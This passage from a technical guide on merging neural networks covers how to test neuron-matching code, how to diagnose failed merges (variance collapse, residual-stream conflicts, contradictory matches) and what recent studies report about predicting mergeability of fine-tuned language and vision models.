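The fraction depends heavily on the baseline. If the naive VGG-11 merge had kept its outdated BatchNorm averages and scored 10%, the level of random guessing, the same matched result would give a recovery of 92%. The fraction also becomes unstable when the naive merge is nearly as good as the parents, because matching then has little to recover and the denominator is close to zero.

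For parents trained on different data, the formula should use the ensemble's score instead of the parents' average. With that change, Stoica and colleagues' results for two halves of CIFAR-10 give a recovery of 7% for weight matching, 35% for activation matching and 81% for ZipIt! with all layers merged.

### Testing the code on a known answer

A bug in the matching code can make two networks seem incompatible. The simplest test is to reorder B's neurons and check that B alone still gives the same outputs. A second test is to shuffle the neurons of one model, match the shuffled copy to the original and average the two. The result should be the original model.

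The *merge-accuracy* experiments applied this test to versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other groups had trained further on Japanese, Thai or Indonesian text. To each version, the researchers added the difference between the official instruction-following model and its base. This raised one version's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, from 17.5% to 37.5%. When they scrambled the version's internal order without changing its function, the same addition lowered its score to 11.0%. Aligning the models before the addition brought the score to 35.5%, so the matching recovered most of the benefit.

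A shared software library had a bug in how it reordered attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in groups of four, and the four heads in each group share keys and values. The library reordered heads individually without moving the keys and values, which changed the model's outputs drastically. Reordering whole groups left the outputs the same to within about one part in a million.

A match that leaves every neuron in place also needs checking. Kwok and colleagues found that weight matching returned only the existing order for their vision transformers and BERT models. This can mean that the models are already aligned or that the search cannot leave its starting point. Shuffling B's neurons and matching again helps distinguish these cases. If the search finds the same pairs from several starting orders, the correspondence is probably real.

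Merging may still raise the loss even when the alignment is correct. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes pairs of models that started as the same function, but with the coordinates inside one model's attention heads rotated. After training with SGD, merging a pair without alignment raised the loss by 0.68, and aligning the models first removed the whole increase. After training with Adam on text, an increase of 0.052 remained even with alignment.

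Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so the path it takes in training depends on the coordinates used for the weights. The two models had learned different attention scores, and no rotation inside the heads could make those scores match. The experiment did not test reordering the heads or the feed-forward neurons.

### Separating a poor match from an unusable one

A single accuracy figure for the merged model mixes several kinds of failure. *Debugging ReBasin* lists four:

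- The match itself may be poor.
- The architecture may prevent the merged network from using a good match.
- Building the match into one set of weights may introduce errors (folding error).
- The normalization layers may have the wrong statistics.

One diagnostic starts with an idealised merge, which combines the two models' matched activations at run time, and then adds the restrictions of a real weight merge one by one. If the idealised merge is already inaccurate, the match is poor or the models' features are incompatible. If accuracy falls only after a particular restriction is added, that restriction is the likely cause.

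A short calculation shows why averaging weights differs from averaging activations. Suppose model A multiplies its activations a by W_A, and the matched model B multiplies its activations b by W_B. Averaging their outputs gives ½(W_A a + W_B b), while a weight merge that receives the average activations gives ¼(W_A + W_B)(a + b). The difference is

¼ (W_A − W_B)(a − b)

If two networks have weights 2 and 1 and activations 3 and 1, their outputs are 6 and 1, which average 3.5. Merging them gives a weight of 1.5 and an activation of 2, so the merged output is 3. This error of 0.5 would disappear if either the weights or the activations were equal, and it grows as both differences grow.

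The shared residual stream was the most important restriction on matching in narrow ResNets. ResNet-20 has three stages of three blocks, and every block in a stage adds its output to the same channels, so one channel order has to work for all three blocks.

Suppose the stream has two channels, and after the first block both networks hold the independent features e and g, each with variance 1. The second block adds a strong new feature, 3f, to channel 1 in network A but to channel 2 in network B.

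| | A's channels | B's channels | Total correlation, same order | Total correlation, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | e, g | e, g | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| After the second block | e + 3f, g | e, g + 3f | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The best match differs between the two positions. An idealised merge can use a different match at each position, but a weight merge must use the same match at both, so better matching at each position would not remove this conflict.

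Trying an alignment found by training is reasonable for a narrow ResNet, but giving the merged network extra channels may address the cause more directly.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the last layers barely change between inputs | Variance collapse | Recalculate the BatchNorm averages, or apply REPAIR or RESCALE |
| Accuracy is good but the loss is high | Outputs have shrunk, so the model is underconfident | Fit one inverse temperature on validation data |
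| The merge fails only at normal width | One residual-stream order has to suit several layers, or too few neurons have counterparts | Combine activations at run time, then keep some neurons or layers separate |
| The merge fails only on one parent's data | That parent's features have no counterparts, or the other parent dominates the blend | Score each task separately, change the blend, or keep the worst-matched neurons separate |
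| Every pair merges but three models do not | The pairwise matches contradict each other, or the models conflict only as a group | Follow neurons from A to B to C and back, then match all the models to one shared order |
| Blends close to one parent beat both parents | The alignment has adapted to its training data | Test on other data, and fine-tune one parent on the same data |

These causes can overlap. A narrow ResNet may have both a conflict in its residual stream and collapsed variance. So it is best to apply the easy corrections before looking for a deeper cause.

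When several models fail to merge, planting an error in the matches can help check whether contradictory matches do enough damage to explain the failure. *TwistedMerge* (2026) made four reordered copies of one MNIST classifier and corrupted one of the matches between them. The accuracy of an ordinary merge fell further as the corruption increased, by up to 0.039 from a base accuracy of 0.863. Matching all four copies to one shared order, as C²M³ does, removed the problem at every level of corruption. If a shared order does not help a real group of models, contradictory matches are probably not the main cause of the failure.

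The merging procedure may also be at fault. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that MergeMany matches each model to the average of the others, although the average of unmatched models usually performs badly. It proposes merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, until one model is left.

### When the neurons are already in order

Matching cannot repair a merge if the neurons already correspond. The *merge-accuracy* study examined 13 published models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, including language versions and a safety model, and all 13 still had the base model's internal order. In the four cases where the researchers ran the full merge, the results were identical with and without matching. A quick check took 44 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for a full match. For models with a known common base, it makes sense to run a check like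 this before matching.

Models fine-tuned from the same base still often fail to merge. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged such language models in groups of eight. Of 25 groups of fine-tuned Mistral-7B models, about two-thirds lost more than 30% of their performance on at least one task, and only one stayed within 10% of the original models on every task. Neuron order is unlikely to explain these failures, although Cao and colleagues did not test for it.

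The task affected accuracy more than the merging method did. Averaging eight Qwen2.5-3B models reduced accuracy by only 2% on judging grammar but by 48% on working out what a pronoun refers to. The choice among five merging methods had no statistically significant effect overall, although on Llama3.1-8B accuracy fell by an average of 66% with DARE, compared with 22% with plain averaging.

Cao and colleagues then merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B models and looked for measures that predicted the damage. Four measures of conflict between the weight changes, including how often they had opposite signs, did not correlate significantly with the damage. The distance between the two models' final hidden states on a few examples from each task correlated significantly for four of the five methods. With 28 pairs, the reported p-values of 0.001 to 0.006 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5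 to 0.6. The distance is therefore a useful warning sign, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Distance might matter for a simple geometric reason. If two models represent an input at points a distance Δ apart, any merged representation is at least Δ/2 from one of them, so the larger of its two squared errors is at least Δ²/4. Cao and colleagues prove a version of this for several models, but their theorem assumes that every weighted average of the models has low loss, which is false for merges that collapse. The theorem also bounds the change in the hidden states, not the loss of accuracy.

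The measure was useful for choosing models. In one group, the worst-affected task lost 71% of its performance. Replacing it with tasks whose hidden states were closer to the others' reduced the group's largest loss to 18% or 19%.

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image model CLIP on 20 tasks and merged each of the 190 possible pairs with five methods. They then fitted a score that combined 28 measurements of the models' weights, activations and gradients, and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. The score's correlation with the merged models' accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the merging method.

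Gradient alignment was the most consistent predictor of successful merging. It measures whether reducing the loss on each of the two tasks would change the weights in similar ways, and Zhou and colleagues estimated it from ten examples per task. How well other measurements predicted success depended on the merging method. On average, two methods shared only 64% of their five most important measurements, and a measurement that predicted success for one method sometimes predicted failure for another. A score fitted to one method should therefore not be trusted for another.

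Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the base model in *Will it Merge?*. They found that models fine-tuned on examples the base already handled well were easier to merge than those fine-tuned on examples it struggled with. Their experiments used only LoRA adapters, which make small, low-rank changes to the weights, and mainly one merging method. Zhou and colleagues argue that mergeability also depends on the partner model and the merging method. Both can be true, since a model may be easy to merge on average but still conflict with a particular partner.

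Wang, Xu and colleagues prove in *Why Do More Experts Fail?* that the limited effective parameter space restricts how many models can be merged successfully, with each additional model bringing a smaller benefit.

*MeRoTune* (2026) recommends aligning and merging two fine-tuned models only if each beats the base model on its own task and neither beats it on the other's task. Otherwise, one model may have learned nothing useful, or may already do both tasks.
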